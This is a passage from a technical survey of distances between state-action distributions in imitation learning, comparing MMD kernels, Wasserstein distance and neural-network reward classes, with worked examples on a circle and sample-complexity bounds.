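MMD²(A_n, B_n) = (16/π²) [κ̂_n + κ̂_{3n}/9 + κ̂_{5n}/25 + …]

The distance therefore depends on how much weight the kernel puts on frequency n and its odd multiples. For a Gaussian of width σ, wrapped around the circle by adding its values over every number of full turns, the weights are

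κ̂_m = σ√(2π) exp(−2π²σ²m²)

For the exponential kernel exp(−|t|/σ), wrapped in the same way, κ̂_m = 2σ/(1 + 4π²σ²m²), which falls much more slowly as m grows. The table uses σ = 0.1 for both kernels and also includes a kernel built from equally weighted sine and cosine features of frequency 4 or lower. Under each kernel, the similarity of a pair with itself is 1 to within 0.01%.

| n | W1 | Features up to frequency 4 | Gaussian kernel | Exponential kernel |
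|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.000033 | 0.090 |

TV is 1 in every row. Between n = 1 and n = 10, W1 falls by a factor of 10 and the Gaussian MMD by a factor of almost 18,000. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so its MMD never reaches zero, but at n = 10 it would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

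This is because the Gaussian kernel's space contains rewards that follow the switching of A₁₀, but their norms are too large for the unit ball. A reward of sin(2πns) for action 1 and −sin(2πns) for action 0 has norm 1/√κ̂_n, which is 2.2 at n = 1 and about 38,600 at n = 10. Scaling the n = 10 reward down to norm 1 leaves a wave with a height of 0.000026. Up to a constant, the Gaussian MMD is also the root-mean-square difference between the two visitation distributions after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/√2. Here that standard deviation is 0.07, wider than the arcs of length 0.05 on which A₁₀ keeps to one action, so the noise blurs the switching.

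Sriperumbudur and colleagues found the same effect for distributions that are not on the circle. They multiplied the density of a uniform or normal distribution by a sine ripple. With 1,000 samples from each of the original and rippled distributions, the estimated MMD² between them shrank towards zero as the ripple became finer. They also proved, under conditions on the kernel, that distinct distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD.

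### Bounds between MMD and W1

A small W1 guarantees a small MMD whenever the kernel is smooth enough for the ground metric. Suppose that for some constant L,

√(k(x,x) + k(y,y) − 2k(x,y)) ≤ L · d(x, y) for every x and y

The left-hand side is the length of k(x, ·) − k(y, ·), which limits how much any reward in the unit ball can change between x and y. Every such reward is therefore 1-Lipschitz after division by L, which gives MMD ≤ L · W1. For the Gaussian kernel on the circle with σ = 0.1, the left-hand side is at most t/σ = 10t when x and y have the same action and their states are t apart. When the actions differ, the left-hand side is √2 and the ground distance is at least 1. The condition therefore holds with L = 10, so MMD ≤ 10 · W1.

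Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove the version in which the left-hand side is itself the ground metric, so L = 1. They also give an upper bound on W1, √(MMD² + 4C), where C is the largest value of k(x, x). This bound never helps, because no two pairs are more than 2√C apart in that metric, which already limits W1 to at most 2√C.

In the other direction, no constant works. Take any kernel on the circle of the form used here that satisfies MMD ≤ L · W1. For distributions concentrated at two points a distance t apart, with the same action, the inequality reads

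2 Σ_m κ̂_m (1 − cos 2πmt) ≤ L²t²

Dividing by t² and letting t go to zero gives Σ_m (2πm)² κ̂_m ≤ L², so the series Σ_m m²κ̂_m converges. Now divide the formula for MMD²(A_n, B_n) by W1² = 1/(16n²):

(MMD/W1)² = (256/π²) Σ_{j odd} n²κ̂_{nj}/j² ≤ (256/π²) Σ_{m≥n} m²κ̂_m

The right-hand side is the tail of a convergent series and goes to zero as n grows. The ratio W1/MMD therefore grows without limit, so no constant C satisfies W1 ≤ C · MMD. For the Gaussian kernel, the ratio is about 760 at n = 10.

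The exponential kernel escapes this argument because it has a sharp peak at zero and satisfies no bound of the form MMD ≤ L · W1. Two point masses 0.0001 apart have an MMD of about 0.045 under it. On the circle, the inequality runs the other way. The squared norm of a reward under this kernel is

‖r‖² = Σ_a [ (1/2σ) ∫ r(s,a)² ds + (σ/2) ∫ r′(s,a)² ds ]

where r′ is the slope along the circle. A 1-Lipschitz reward has a slope of at most 1, and since no two pairs are more than 1.5 apart, subtracting a constant keeps it between −0.75 and 0.75. With σ = 0.1, its squared norm is then at most 2 × (5 × 0.5625 + 0.05) = 5.725. Every 1-Lipschitz reward therefore has norm at most 2.4, up to a constant, and W1 ≤ 2.4 · MMD.

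So Chen and colleagues' warning about kernel rewards is right for the finite features they use, and partly right for a Gaussian kernel, whose MMD can be tiny when W1 is not. It is wrong for the exponential kernel on the circle, where a small MMD implies a small W1. This implication does not carry over to states with two or more dimensions, where the exponential kernel's space no longer contains every 1-Lipschitz reward.

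### Choosing the bandwidth

Narrowing the Gaussian makes the MMD sensitive to finer differences, but there is still a scale below which it is close to zero. Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the MMD between A₁₀ and B₁₀ from 0.000033 to 0.18, but the MMD between A₁₀₀ and B₁₀₀ is only 0.00001 at σ = 0.01.

Too narrow a bandwidth makes the MMD nearly the same for moderate and large differences between policies. The MMD between two drivers who always steer at fixed angles t degrees apart is √(2 − 2 exp(−t²/2σ²)), which levels off at √2. With σ = 0.01 degrees, MMD has the same defect as TV, because drivers at 10.1 and 90 degrees are equally far from one at 10. With σ = 1, those distances are 0.1 and 1.41. But drivers at 15 and 90 degrees are still equally far from the one at 10, to several decimal places, so a learner starting at 90 would get almost no signal that 15 is better.

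The usual rule for choosing σ is the median heuristic, which sets it to the median distance between pairs of data points. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call it a safe choice in many circumstances but say there is little theoretical understanding of why. The circle example shows that it can go wrong because it measures how spread out the states are, not where the policies differ. The median distance between two uniformly random positions is 0.25 whatever the policies do, and with σ = 0.25, the MMD is 0.54 at n = 1 but only 0.0039 at n = 3.

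The rule does better when the difference is a shift in the mean. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) considers tests that use MMD to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Bandwidths that grow more slowly than √d do poorly at detecting a difference in means in d dimensions, and the median distance grows at about the right rate. Detecting a shift in the mean therefore calls for a larger bandwidth than detecting fine detail does.

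Another approach is to pick the bandwidth that maximizes the MMD. For A_n and B_n this bandwidth is about 1/(2πn), and the distance is about 0.63/√n, or 0.20 at n = 10. The largest MMD over a range of bandwidths is also an R-distance, with R the union of the kernels' unit balls, but computing it again requires a search, though only over the bandwidth. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) notes that maximizing the MMD is not the best choice for a statistical test, because it ignores the variance of the estimate.

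### Imitation by kernel mean embedding

Kim and Park turned the closed form into an imitation method, generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL). In each round, the learner runs its current policy and gives every state-action pair it visited a cost equal to the pair's average similarity to the learner's own pairs minus its average similarity to the expert's. This cost is the witness function up to scale and is computed directly from the samples, so GMMIL doesn't need to train a discriminator. A standard reinforcement learning step, trust region policy optimisation, then lowers the expected cost.

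The kernel is a sum of two Gaussians, with bandwidths chosen by the median heuristic. The first Gaussian's bandwidth comes from distances among the pooled pairs of the expert and the untrained policy. The expert and the untrained policy are far apart, so this Gaussian gives a signal early in training. The second Gaussian's bandwidth comes from distances among the expert's pairs alone, and this Gaussian matters once the learner is close to the expert.

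Kim and Park tested GMMIL on nine simulated control tasks, reusing the network architectures and optimiser settings of Ho and Ermon. The largest task, a humanoid, has 376 observed variables and 17 action variables. GMMIL matched or outperformed GAIL, by up to 41% when demonstrations were scarce. With few demonstrations, GAIL's performance, unlike GMMIL's, dropped sharply on three tasks. GMMIL also needed fewer rounds on most tasks. When both methods took five policy steps per round on the same data, GMMIL trained stably, while GAIL made no meaningful progress on many tasks.

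Kim and Park also compared GMMIL with feature matching on the raw state and action variables. This is equivalent to replacing the Gaussian kernels with xᵀy, so the learner only has to match the expert's average state and action. Feature matching performed poorly, especially on the high-dimensional tasks. It used the same policy networks and kind of policy step as GMMIL, so this is good evidence that the richer reward class matters. The comparison with GAIL is harder to interpret, because GMMIL uses a different distance and also has no discriminator to train. Kim and Park suspect that training the discriminator causes GAIL's trouble with scarce data, but they did not test later versions of adversarial training that address this.

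*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) compared GMMIL with six other methods in a single codebase, with 20 rounds of automatic tuning for each method and task. The table gives the average return of GMMIL and two of the other methods over five runs on four simulated robots.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
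| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |

Arulkumaran and Lillrank found that GMMIL performed best overall and was the only method that worked consistently, although its HalfCheetah returns had a standard deviation of 546. It also required the most computing resources. Because it compares every pair with every other, it used 14.5 gigabytes of memory on Hopper, against 0.6 for GAIL, and took about a third longer to train. They also point out that its kernel is fixed, so unlike a trained network, it can't learn which features matter.

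Two details of the set-up weaken the result as evidence for MMD. The tuning used the true reward, which an imitation learner would not normally have. On two of the four robots, the tuning also switched off the part of the cost function that measures similarity to the learner's own pairs. Without that part, the learner no longer minimises the MMD. Its reward is the average similarity to the expert's pairs, so it does best by spending as much time as possible where that similarity is highest, even if the expert divides its time among many places.

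## Rewards from small neural networks

In most adversarial imitation methods, the reward is a neural network that the algorithm trains alongside the policy. The usual building block is the ReLU ("rectified linear unit") neuron, which takes a state-action pair x, written as a list of numbers, and outputs max(0, w·x + b). Training can adjust the weights w and the bias b, which are called parameters. A network combines the outputs of many neurons, often in several layers. The neural net distance is the R-distance for a fixed set of networks with a limited number of parameters and a limit on how large the parameter values can be. Without the limit on parameter values, the distance could be infinite.

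Two results about this distance seem to contradict each other. Networks with few parameters miss enormous differences between distributions, yet a single neuron is enough to separate any two distributions.

### What a limited number of parameters misses

Arora and colleagues proved that networks with p parameters cannot separate a distribution from a large enough sample of it. For any distribution, a sample of about p/ε² equally weighted points is enough, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With high probability, the average of every network in the class over the sample is within ε of its average over the distribution.

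The proof starts with a single reward between 0 and 1. Its average over N random points differs from the true average by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). The class contains infinitely many rewards, but each is within ε of a reward on a grid of roughly (L/ε)^p parameter settings, where p is the number of parameters and L measures how quickly the output changes with them. The probability that any reward on the grid has an error above ε is at most (L/ε)^p times the bound for a single reward. This product is small once N is well above p log(L/ε)/ε².

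A sample of this size may leave out most of what the original distribution contains. In high dimensions, the W1 distance between the sample and the original can stay above 1. Arora and colleagues add that giving the network more data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the network's size.

On the circle, every policy visits the states uniformly, so no policy's visitation distribution sits on finitely many points, but the same argument works on the actions. The policy C tosses a fair coin in every state. We can build a deterministic policy D by splitting the circle into N equal arcs, tossing one coin for each arc in advance, and always taking the action that the current arc's coin chose. For a reward between 0 and 1, J(D; r) − J(C; r) is a sum of N independent terms, each with mean zero and size at most 1/(2N). Counting rewards as before shows that with N around p/ε², some set of coin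 tosses leaves D within ε of C for every network in the class. With p = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this takes 100,000 arcs, before the logarithmic factor. The TV between D and C is still 1/2.

### Why a single neuron separates all distributions

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, asked when a distance of zero implies that two distributions are the same. If every reward in R has the same average under both distributions, so does every weighted sum of those rewards and every limit of such sums. A zero distance therefore implies that the distributions are the same if the weighted sums, which make up the span of R, can come arbitrarily close to every bounded continuous function. On a compact space this condition is also necessary. A frozen list of 512 features fails it, because its span has only 512 dimensions.

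The class of single ReLU neurons with bounded weights gives a true distance between distributions on any compact set. Weighted sums of these neurons are networks with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous function on the set if the layer is wide enough, so two distributions that give every neuron the same expected output must be equal. Bounding w and b doesn't change this, because multiplying both by a positive number only multiplies the neuron's output by that number.

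Zhang, Zhou and colleagues say that bounded weights would break this property for smooth activations such as tanh. That seems too pessimistic for exact separation. Suppose tanh(t w·x + b) has the same average under two distributions on a bounded set, for every direction w, every small t and every b in some interval. Differentiating j times with respect to t at t = 0 shows that (w·x)^j also has the same average under both, for every j, and on a bounded set these averages determine the distribution. Smooth neurons do separate distributions more weakly, however. If the state on the circle enters the network as the point (cos 2πs, sin 2πs), the largest difference between a bounded tanh neuron's averages under A_n and B_n shrinks exponentially as n grows. For a ReLU neuron, which has a kink, it shrinks only like 1/n².

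This does not contradict Arora and colleagues, because their sample is within ε of the original distribution but not at distance zero. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues prove that on a compact set the single-neuron distance goes to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly, as W1 does. They also note that the ratio of a standard distance to the neural one can be arbitrarily large. A neural net distance of zero can therefore show that two distributions are equal, but a distance of 0.001 may be very weak evidence that they are close in a standard distance.

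### Rewards with k straight pieces

The circle shows how the ratio grows. The rewards here are continuous in the state and, for each action, consist of at most k straight pieces with slope at most 1. A network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, taking the state as a number from 0 to 1, has at most one kink per neuron for each action. So it has at most m + 1 pieces around the circle, provided that its values at 0 and 1 match.

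Fix one action and let g(s) be its reward. Let Q be the running total of the pattern q_n, shifted so that its average is zero. Q is a triangular wave between −1/(4n) and 1/(4n), and integrating by parts gives

∫ q_n(s) g(s) ds = −∫ Q(s) g′(s) ds

On each straight piece, g′ is a constant of size at most 1, so the piece contributes at most the size of the integral of Q over it. The humps of Q alternate in sign and cancel, so this integral never exceeds the area of one hump, which is ½ × 1/(2n) × 1/(4n) = 1/(16n²). With k pieces for each of the two actions,

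distance between A_n and B_n ≤ k/(8n²)

For k = 2 and odd n the bound is exact. The best reward for action 1 rises over half the circle and falls over the other half, turning in the middle of two opposite arcs, and the reward for action 0 is its negative. At k = 2n the bound reaches 1/(4n), which is W1. The class then contains the triangular wave that served as the witness for W1, and more pieces add nothing. At n = 100:

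| Pieces per action | Distance between A₁₀₀ and B₁₀₀ | As a share of W1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | At most 0.000025 | At most 1% |
| 20 | At most 0.00025 | At most 10% |
| 200 or more | 0.0025 | 100% |

For any fixed k, W1 is at least 2n/k times the small-network distance, and this factor grows without limit as n increases, so Chen and colleagues are right to warn about small networks. But W1 is already only 0.0025 for these two policies, even though they never agree, so the small network worsens a problem that W1 already has.

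The number of neurons needed to produce k pieces depends on how they are arranged. Two neurons can compute |x − c|, which folds a line at c without making it steeper, and each further fold can double the number of pieces. At n = 128 the witness has 256 pieces. A deep network can produce them with nine folds and about thirty neurons, including those that carry the action forward and reverse the sign. A network with a single hidden layer needs more than 250 neurons.

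Zhang, Zhou and colleagues have a general way to measure what a class misses. Suppose a reward g lies outside R but in its span, and let ‖g‖ be the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, with which rewards in R add up to g. Then

|J(π; g) − J(π′; g)| ≤ ‖g‖ · d_R(π, π′)

The witness g for W1 separates A_n and B_n by at least n times as much as any two-piece reward does, so ‖g‖ for the two-piece class is at least n. Rewards from a larger network may have the same span as those from a smaller one, but they combine to give the same reward with less total weight, so the distance they define is stronger.

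A small neural distance guarantees less in higher dimensions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues consider single ReLU neurons with unit weights and inputs in the unit ball of d dimensions. They show that if the neural distance is δ, the difference in expected reward for any 1-Lipschitz reward with values between −1 and 1 is at most of order δ^(2/(d+3)), up to logarithmic factors. In one dimension this bound scales as the square root of δ, the same relation as on the circle, where W1 is 1/(4n) and the two-piece distance is about 1/(4n²). In 20 dimensions, halving the bound requires a δ about 2,900 times smaller.

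### Learned features and fixed features

Training a network's hidden neurons changes its features, whereas a kernel's features stay the same. *Separation Results between Fixed-Kernel and Feature-Learning Probability Metrics* (Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh, 2021) shows how much this can matter by comparing two classes of infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. In the learned-feature class, the network can put its output weight on neurons pointing in any direction, but the total weight is limited. In the fixed-feature class, the neurons' directions are spread evenly over the sphere, and the mean square of the output weights is limited.

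Let D(θ) be the difference between two distributions in the average output of the neuron with direction θ. Then

learned-feature distance = max over θ of |D(θ)|

fixed-feature distance = √(average of D(θ)² over θ)

The fixed-feature distance is a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). When the network's total weight is limited, the learned-feature distance equals that of a single neuron, even at infinite width, because adding mixtures of rewards to a reward class never increases its R-distance.

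Their example uses two distributions on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Both depend only on latitude relative to some axis, and they occupy alternating bands. One covers the bands where a Legendre polynomial of degree k is positive and the other covers the rest, so they never overlap, much like A_n and B_n. D(θ) turns out to follow the same polynomial. It is largest in size for a neuron pointing along the axis, and its mean square is smaller than the square of this maximum by a factor of

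N = (2k + d − 2)(k + d − 3)! / (k! (d − 2)!)

So the learned-feature distance is √N times the fixed-feature one. The ratio is 261 when d = k = 10 and about 226,000 when d = k = 20, and it grows exponentially if k grows in proportion to d. In high dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the axis, so an average over directions is tiny even when one direction gives a large difference. In the plane, N is 2 for every k and the ratio is only 1.4, so fine detail alone, as on the circle, does not give learned features much of an advantage.

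In a simulation with k = 6, the learned-feature distance stayed nearly constant as the dimension rose, while the fixed-feature distance fell so far that Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh used 4.4 billion samples to estimate it. They found the same pattern with a more ordinary pair of distributions, a standard Gaussian and one whose variance was 0.1 instead of 1 in a single direction. In high dimensions, with 100,000 samples of each, the fixed-feature distance between them was no larger than between two samples of the same Gaussian.

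These neurons have no bias in the sphere example, so both distances miss some differences between distributions. Since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the average output of a ReLU neuron without a bias depends only on the distribution's mean and on features that are the same at x and −x. Both distances are therefore zero for odd k from 3 upwards. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh prove that adding a bias turns both into true distances.

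For neurons with a bias and inputs in a bounded ball, they also compare the learned-feature distance with the max-sliced Wasserstein distance, which is the largest W1 distance between the two distributions after projecting both onto a line. The learned-feature distance is at most this value and at least its square, up to constants and logarithmic factors that do not depend on the dimension. A single neuron depends on only one projection of its input, so if two distributions differ little in every projection, the neuron's average output also differs little between them.

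### Networks that stay near their initial weights

Zhang, Cai and colleagues proved that adversarial imitation with neural networks converges, but for a reward class that behaves much more like a kernel than the word "network" suggests. Their reward is 1/(1−γ) times

u(x) = (1/√m) Σ_l b_l max(0, W_l·x)

with m hidden neurons. Each b_l is +1 or −1 at random and never changes. The weights W start at random values W₀ and may move a total distance of at most B, counted over all the neurons together. Each neuron starts with a length of about 1, and its typical movement is at most B/√m. With B = 1 and m = 10,000, that is 0.01.

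Because the neurons barely turn, few of them switch on or off for a given x, and u is nearly linear in W. The reward class is then close to a list of features that the random start fixed, with a limit on the length of the weight vector. As m grows, the kernel of these features tends to

k(x, y) = x·y (π − angle between x and y) / 2π

Zhang, Cai and colleagues describe one initialisation that pairs the neurons so that the starting reward is zero everywhere. With this initialisation, the R-distance is approximately B/(1−γ) times the MMD for this kernel.

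Under a mild condition on the distributions, treating the network as linear gives an average error in u of order B^(3/2) m^(−1/4), so reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many neurons. At m = 256, the factor m^(−1/4) is still 0.25. The kernel description may therefore be poor for networks of ordinary width, especially if B is large.

The algorithm alternates between a natural policy gradient step for the learner and a gradient step for the reward, which it then projects back into the allowed ball. After T rounds, it outputs a policy that picks one of the T policies at random before the first step and follows it throughout. In the regime that the convergence theorem covers, the expected R-distance from the expert to this policy is at most of order 1/√T, plus a term for any penalty on the reward. Chen and colleagues had shown only that training approaches a stationary point, which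 need not be a good policy.

The theorem also assumes that the learner's visits cover the expert's well enough and that the transition rule has a certain linear form. It requires a width of order T⁶, times a factor that depends on the size limits. Halving the distance takes four times as many rounds and 4,096 times as many neurons. At the required width, the error of the linear approximation shrinks like T^(−3/2), faster than the guaranteed distance. So wherever the theorem applies, the reward class is effectively a kernel class, on the fixed-feature side of Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh's comparison. The proof also relies on this near-linearity, which makes the search for the worst reward an almost concave problem with no bad local optima.

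This class has no bias either, so multiplying an input by a positive number c multiplies the reward by c. Suppose one policy always produces the same input vector x, and another produces x/2 half of the time and 3x/2 the other half. Every reward in the class has the same average under both policies, whatever the network's width, so the distance between them is zero. Appending a constant 1 to every input would supply the missing bias and fix this particular failure.

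### Reward networks matched to the learner

Arora and colleagues' result leaves designers with a tradeoff, because a small class of reward functions misses differences between distributions, while the distance defined by a very large class is hard to estimate from data. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) argue in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* that a reward network only has to separate the true distribution from those the learner can produce. The learner usually can't produce the sample in Arora and colleagues' result.

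On the circle, for example, rewards with 20 pieces include a witness for each pair A_n and B_n with n up to 10, so the distance they define equals W1 for all ten pairs. The same class would miss most of the difference at n = 100.

Bai and colleagues prove results of this kind for several families of distributions. For Gaussians with bounded means and well-behaved covariances, the distance defined by single ReLU neurons is at most W1 and at least a constant times W1/√d, with a further factor that depends on how unequal the variances are. The factor of √d is unavoidable for any class whose functions each depend on only one projection of the input.

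Their main result concerns data that an invertible neural network produces from Gaussian noise. If p and q are two such distributions, the reward log p(x) − log q(x) has an expected difference of exactly

E_p[log p − log q] − E_q[log p − log q] = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

An invertible network can be run backwards layer by layer, so a reward network with up to two more layers than the generator can compute this function. For these distributions the sum of the two divergences is at least a constant times W1². Therefore

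W1² ≲ neural net distance ≲ W1

where ≲ hides factors that depend on the dimension and the generator, and the right-hand side has an additional term that is exponentially small in the dimension. When the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the divergences can be infinite. Bai and colleagues then blur both distributions with Gaussian noise before comparing them, and obtain a weaker guarantee of the same type.

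Bai and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, which their theorems do not cover, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on points from a circle and a spiral in the plane. The neural net distance and W1 rose and fell together during training. They conjecture that when generators fail to reproduce the variety in their data, the cause is often poor optimisation rather than a weak reward class. Two-dimensional curves are limited evidence for this in high dimensions, where the gap between the distances should be widest.

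The reply needs further work before it applies to policies. On the circle, all policies visit states equally often, so the ideal reward is log π(a|s) − log π′(a|s). A network somewhat larger than the two policy networks could compute it, provided neither policy ever gives an action zero probability. In most decision processes, the ratio of visitation distributions also depends on how often each policy reaches each state. Those frequencies depend on the transition rule, which the designer may not know. The expert may also not belong to the learner's family. Bai and colleagues point out that some restriction is unavoidable, because an arbitrary network could generate pseudorandom patterns that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones.

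### Clipped weights and gradient penalties

Many methods with "Wasserstein" in their name train a reward network, which this literature calls a critic, and limit its steepness to try to compute W1. The original Wasserstein GAN of 2017 limited steepness by weight clipping, which forces every weight back into a small interval after each update. Clipping makes the critic K-Lipschitz for some K that depends on the architecture, but the clipped networks don't include every K-Lipschitz function.

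On the circle, a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons and all weights between −0.01 and 0.01 has a slope of at most 64 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0064, and its reward for each action has at most 65 linear pieces. The distance between A₁₀₀ and B₁₀₀ is then at most 0.0064 × 65/80,000, or about 0.000005. Dividing by 0.0064 to correct for the slope raises this bound to about 0.0008, which is still only a third of W1. The rest of the gap comes from reward functions that the network cannot represent. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues remark that a Lipschitz limit makes the class smaller, so it can't help separate distributions, though it may stabilise training.

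The later gradient penalty replaces limits on the weights with a penalty on the critic whenever the length of its gradient differs from 1. The penalty applies only at random points on lines between real and generated samples, so the critic may be too steep elsewhere. Even at the sampled points, the penalty discourages steep gradients but doesn't rule them out. Training also stops after a few steps, usually well before the critic is optimal.

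Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) measured the resulting error in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They fixed two sets of 10,000 small photographs and used linear programming to find the exact W1 between them, 41.21. They then trained critics with a gradient penalty on these two sets for 300,000 steps, far longer than a critic normally trains before its opponent changes. They divided each critic's estimate by the steepest gradient they found, and the results were about a tenth of the exact W1. The true error may be larger, because the critic may be steeper than the steepest gradient they found. High dimension doesn't fully explain the error, because in a test with points in the plane, W1 was still 6.92 times the corrected estimate at the end of training.

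Using the c-transform avoids the need to limit how steep f is. For any function f, its c-transform f^c at a point y is the smallest value of ‖x − y‖ − f(x) over all x. So f(x) + f^c(y) is at most ‖x − y‖, and the average of f under one distribution plus the average of f^c under the other is at most W1, with equality for the best f. When Stanczuk and colleagues trained an image generator this way, the critic's loss closely matched the W1 between each small batch of real images and the generated batch. But the generated faces were blurry, while those from a generator trained with the gradient penalty looked realistic.

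They conclude that W1 is a poor target for images, partly because batches misrepresent the full distributions and partly because the ground metric compares images pixel by pixel. An imitation learner with a well-chosen ground metric may avoid the second problem. Either way, a critic can be useful for training even when its loss is far from W1.

More recent imitation work builds the steepness limit into the form of the reward. Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, start from a network f₀ with random weights that never change. A second network f, with the same architecture, learns to match the outputs of f₀ on the expert's state-action pairs and to differ from them on the learner's. If ℓ is the loss that measures the mismatch, the potential is

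h(x) = ℓ(f(x), f₀(x))

and the learner's reward is exp(−h(x)), which is highest where the two networks agree. Blondé and colleagues report strong results on simulated control tasks, including a humanoid, with as few as 20 expert transitions.

To keep h 1-Lipschitz, they bound its steepness by the steepness of ℓ times the sum of the steepnesses of f and f₀, and keep that bound at or below 1. Only f changes during training, so the designer can set ℓ and f₀ in advance. They then equate the largest difference in the average of h between learner and expert with W1. Strictly, this holds only if some potential of this form is a witness for W1, and the bound makes that harder to satisfy because it rules out some potentials that are 1-Lipschitz. If f equals f₀, for example, h is zero everywhere, but the bound still includes the steepness of both networks and can exceed 1.

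When the critic is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, the difference between its average values under the two policies is a lower bound on W1, because every 1-Lipschitz reward gives one. A gradient penalty does not guarantee this, because the critic can be too steep between the checked points and so overstate the distance as well as understate it.

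## Estimating the distance from a limited set of demonstrations

An imitation learner doesn't know the expert's visitation distribution ν_E. It has only a record of m state-action pairs x₁, …, x_m, and the usual estimate of ν_E, written ν̂, puts a weight of 1/m on each of them. For now, suppose that the pairs are independent draws from ν_E and that R contains −r whenever it contains r. By the triangle inequality, the estimated distance to any learner's distribution ν_L satisfies

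|d_R(ν̂, ν_L) − d_R(ν_E, ν_L)| ≤ d_R(ν̂, ν_E) = sup_{r∈R} |(1/m) Σ_i r(x_i) − J(π_E; r)|

The right-hand side, d_R(ν̂, ν_E), is the largest gap, over rewards in R, between a reward's average on the demonstrations and its true expected value. If the learner's distribution is also estimated from a sample, that sample's largest error adds to the bound. When a learner minimises the estimated distance, the error from the demonstrations can affect the estimates for both its chosen policy and the best policy, so its true distance from the expert exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most 2 · d_R(ν̂, ν_E).

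Adding rewards to R can raise the worst sampling error but never lower it, so using a class that separates more policies can also make the distance harder to estimate. TV is the extreme case. If ν_E is continuous, a reward of 1 on the recorded pairs and 0 elsewhere has mean 1 under ν̂ and 0 under ν_E, so the TV between them is 1 however many pairs are recorded. For a single fixed reward between 0 and 1, the typical error is at most 1/(2√m).

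### Measuring the size of a reward class

The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions such that every reward in R is within ε of one of them at every state-action pair. For rewards between −1 and 1, it leads to the bound

expected worst sampling error ≤ 2ε + √(2 log(2N(ε)) / m)

The square-root term comes from checking N(ε) functions at once, and the 2ε term covers the gap between a reward and its nearest function on the list. For a network with p parameters, log N(ε) grows only like p log(1/ε). For 1-Lipschitz rewards it grows far faster. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) shows this by dividing the unit cube in d dimensions into small cubes and rounding the reward on each. Once the value on one small cube is known, a neighbouring cube can take at most five rounded values. The number of functions is therefore at most 5 to the power of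 the number of small cubes, and log N(ε) is of order (4√d/ε)^d. In ten dimensions, halving ε multiplies this by 1,024.

A sharper method, called chaining, combines all scales from coarse to fine:

expected worst sampling error ≲ τ + (1/√m) ∫_τ √(log N(ε)) dε

One may choose any τ. For rewards computed by a network, the integral stays finite as τ goes to zero, so the error shrinks like 1/√m. For 1-Lipschitz rewards with d above 2, the integral grows without limit as τ goes to zero, and the best choice of τ makes both terms of order m^(−1/d).

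Rademacher complexity measures the size of R in another way, by how well its rewards can match pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each recorded pair to get signs σ_i of +1 or −1, and look for the reward that correlates best with them:

Rad_m(R) = E sup_{r∈R} |(1/m) Σ_i σ_i r(x_i)|

If R contains every reward function with values between −1 and 1, and the m recorded pairs are all different, some reward in R matches the random sign assigned to every pair, so the Rademacher complexity is 1. A single fixed reward matches the signs only by chance, and its correlation with them is usually no larger than about 1/√m.

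The expected worst sampling error is at most 2 · Rad_m(R). The proof uses a second record x₁′, …, x_m′ from the same expert. The true expected reward is the expected value of this record's average reward, so the expected worst error is at most the expected worst difference between the two records' average rewards. Exchanging x_i and x_i′ does not change the probabilities, so we can multiply each r(x_i) − r(x_i′) by a random sign without changing that expectation. Splitting the differences into one sum per record then bounds the expectation by two Rademacher complexities, one for each record.

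Arora and colleagues bound the error of the neural net distance by counting parameters. Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, use Rademacher complexity instead. For ReLU networks with bounded inputs, their bound is proportional to the largest input length, the product of the limits on the layers' weight norms, and the square root of the depth, all divided by √m. With those limits fixed, widening the network doesn't raise the bound. They also prove that no estimator can improve on the rate 1/√m. For any estimator, there are distributions for which, with probability at least 1/4, the error is at least 0.17/√m times the input length and the weight limits.

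### Samples needed for an error of 0.1

For distributions on the d-dimensional unit cube, Chewi and colleagues bound the expected W1 error of ν̂ by a quantity of order √d times a rate that depends on the dimension: 1/√m for d = 1, √(log m / m) for d = 2, and m^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3. These bounds omit constants, so working out a sample size requires a more explicit calculation.

Let the expert's distribution be uniform on the cube, with the ordinary Euclidean distance as the ground metric. Any transport plan must move all the weight onto the m recorded points. If V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, the balls of radius t around these points cover at most mVt^d of the cube. The rest of the weight has to travel further than t, so

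W1(ν̂, ν_E) ≥ ∫₀^ρ (1 − mVt^d) dt = ρd/(d+1), where ρ = (mV)^(−1/d)

This slightly sharpens a bound that Chewi and colleagues set as an exercise, and it holds for every possible record, including the luckiest.

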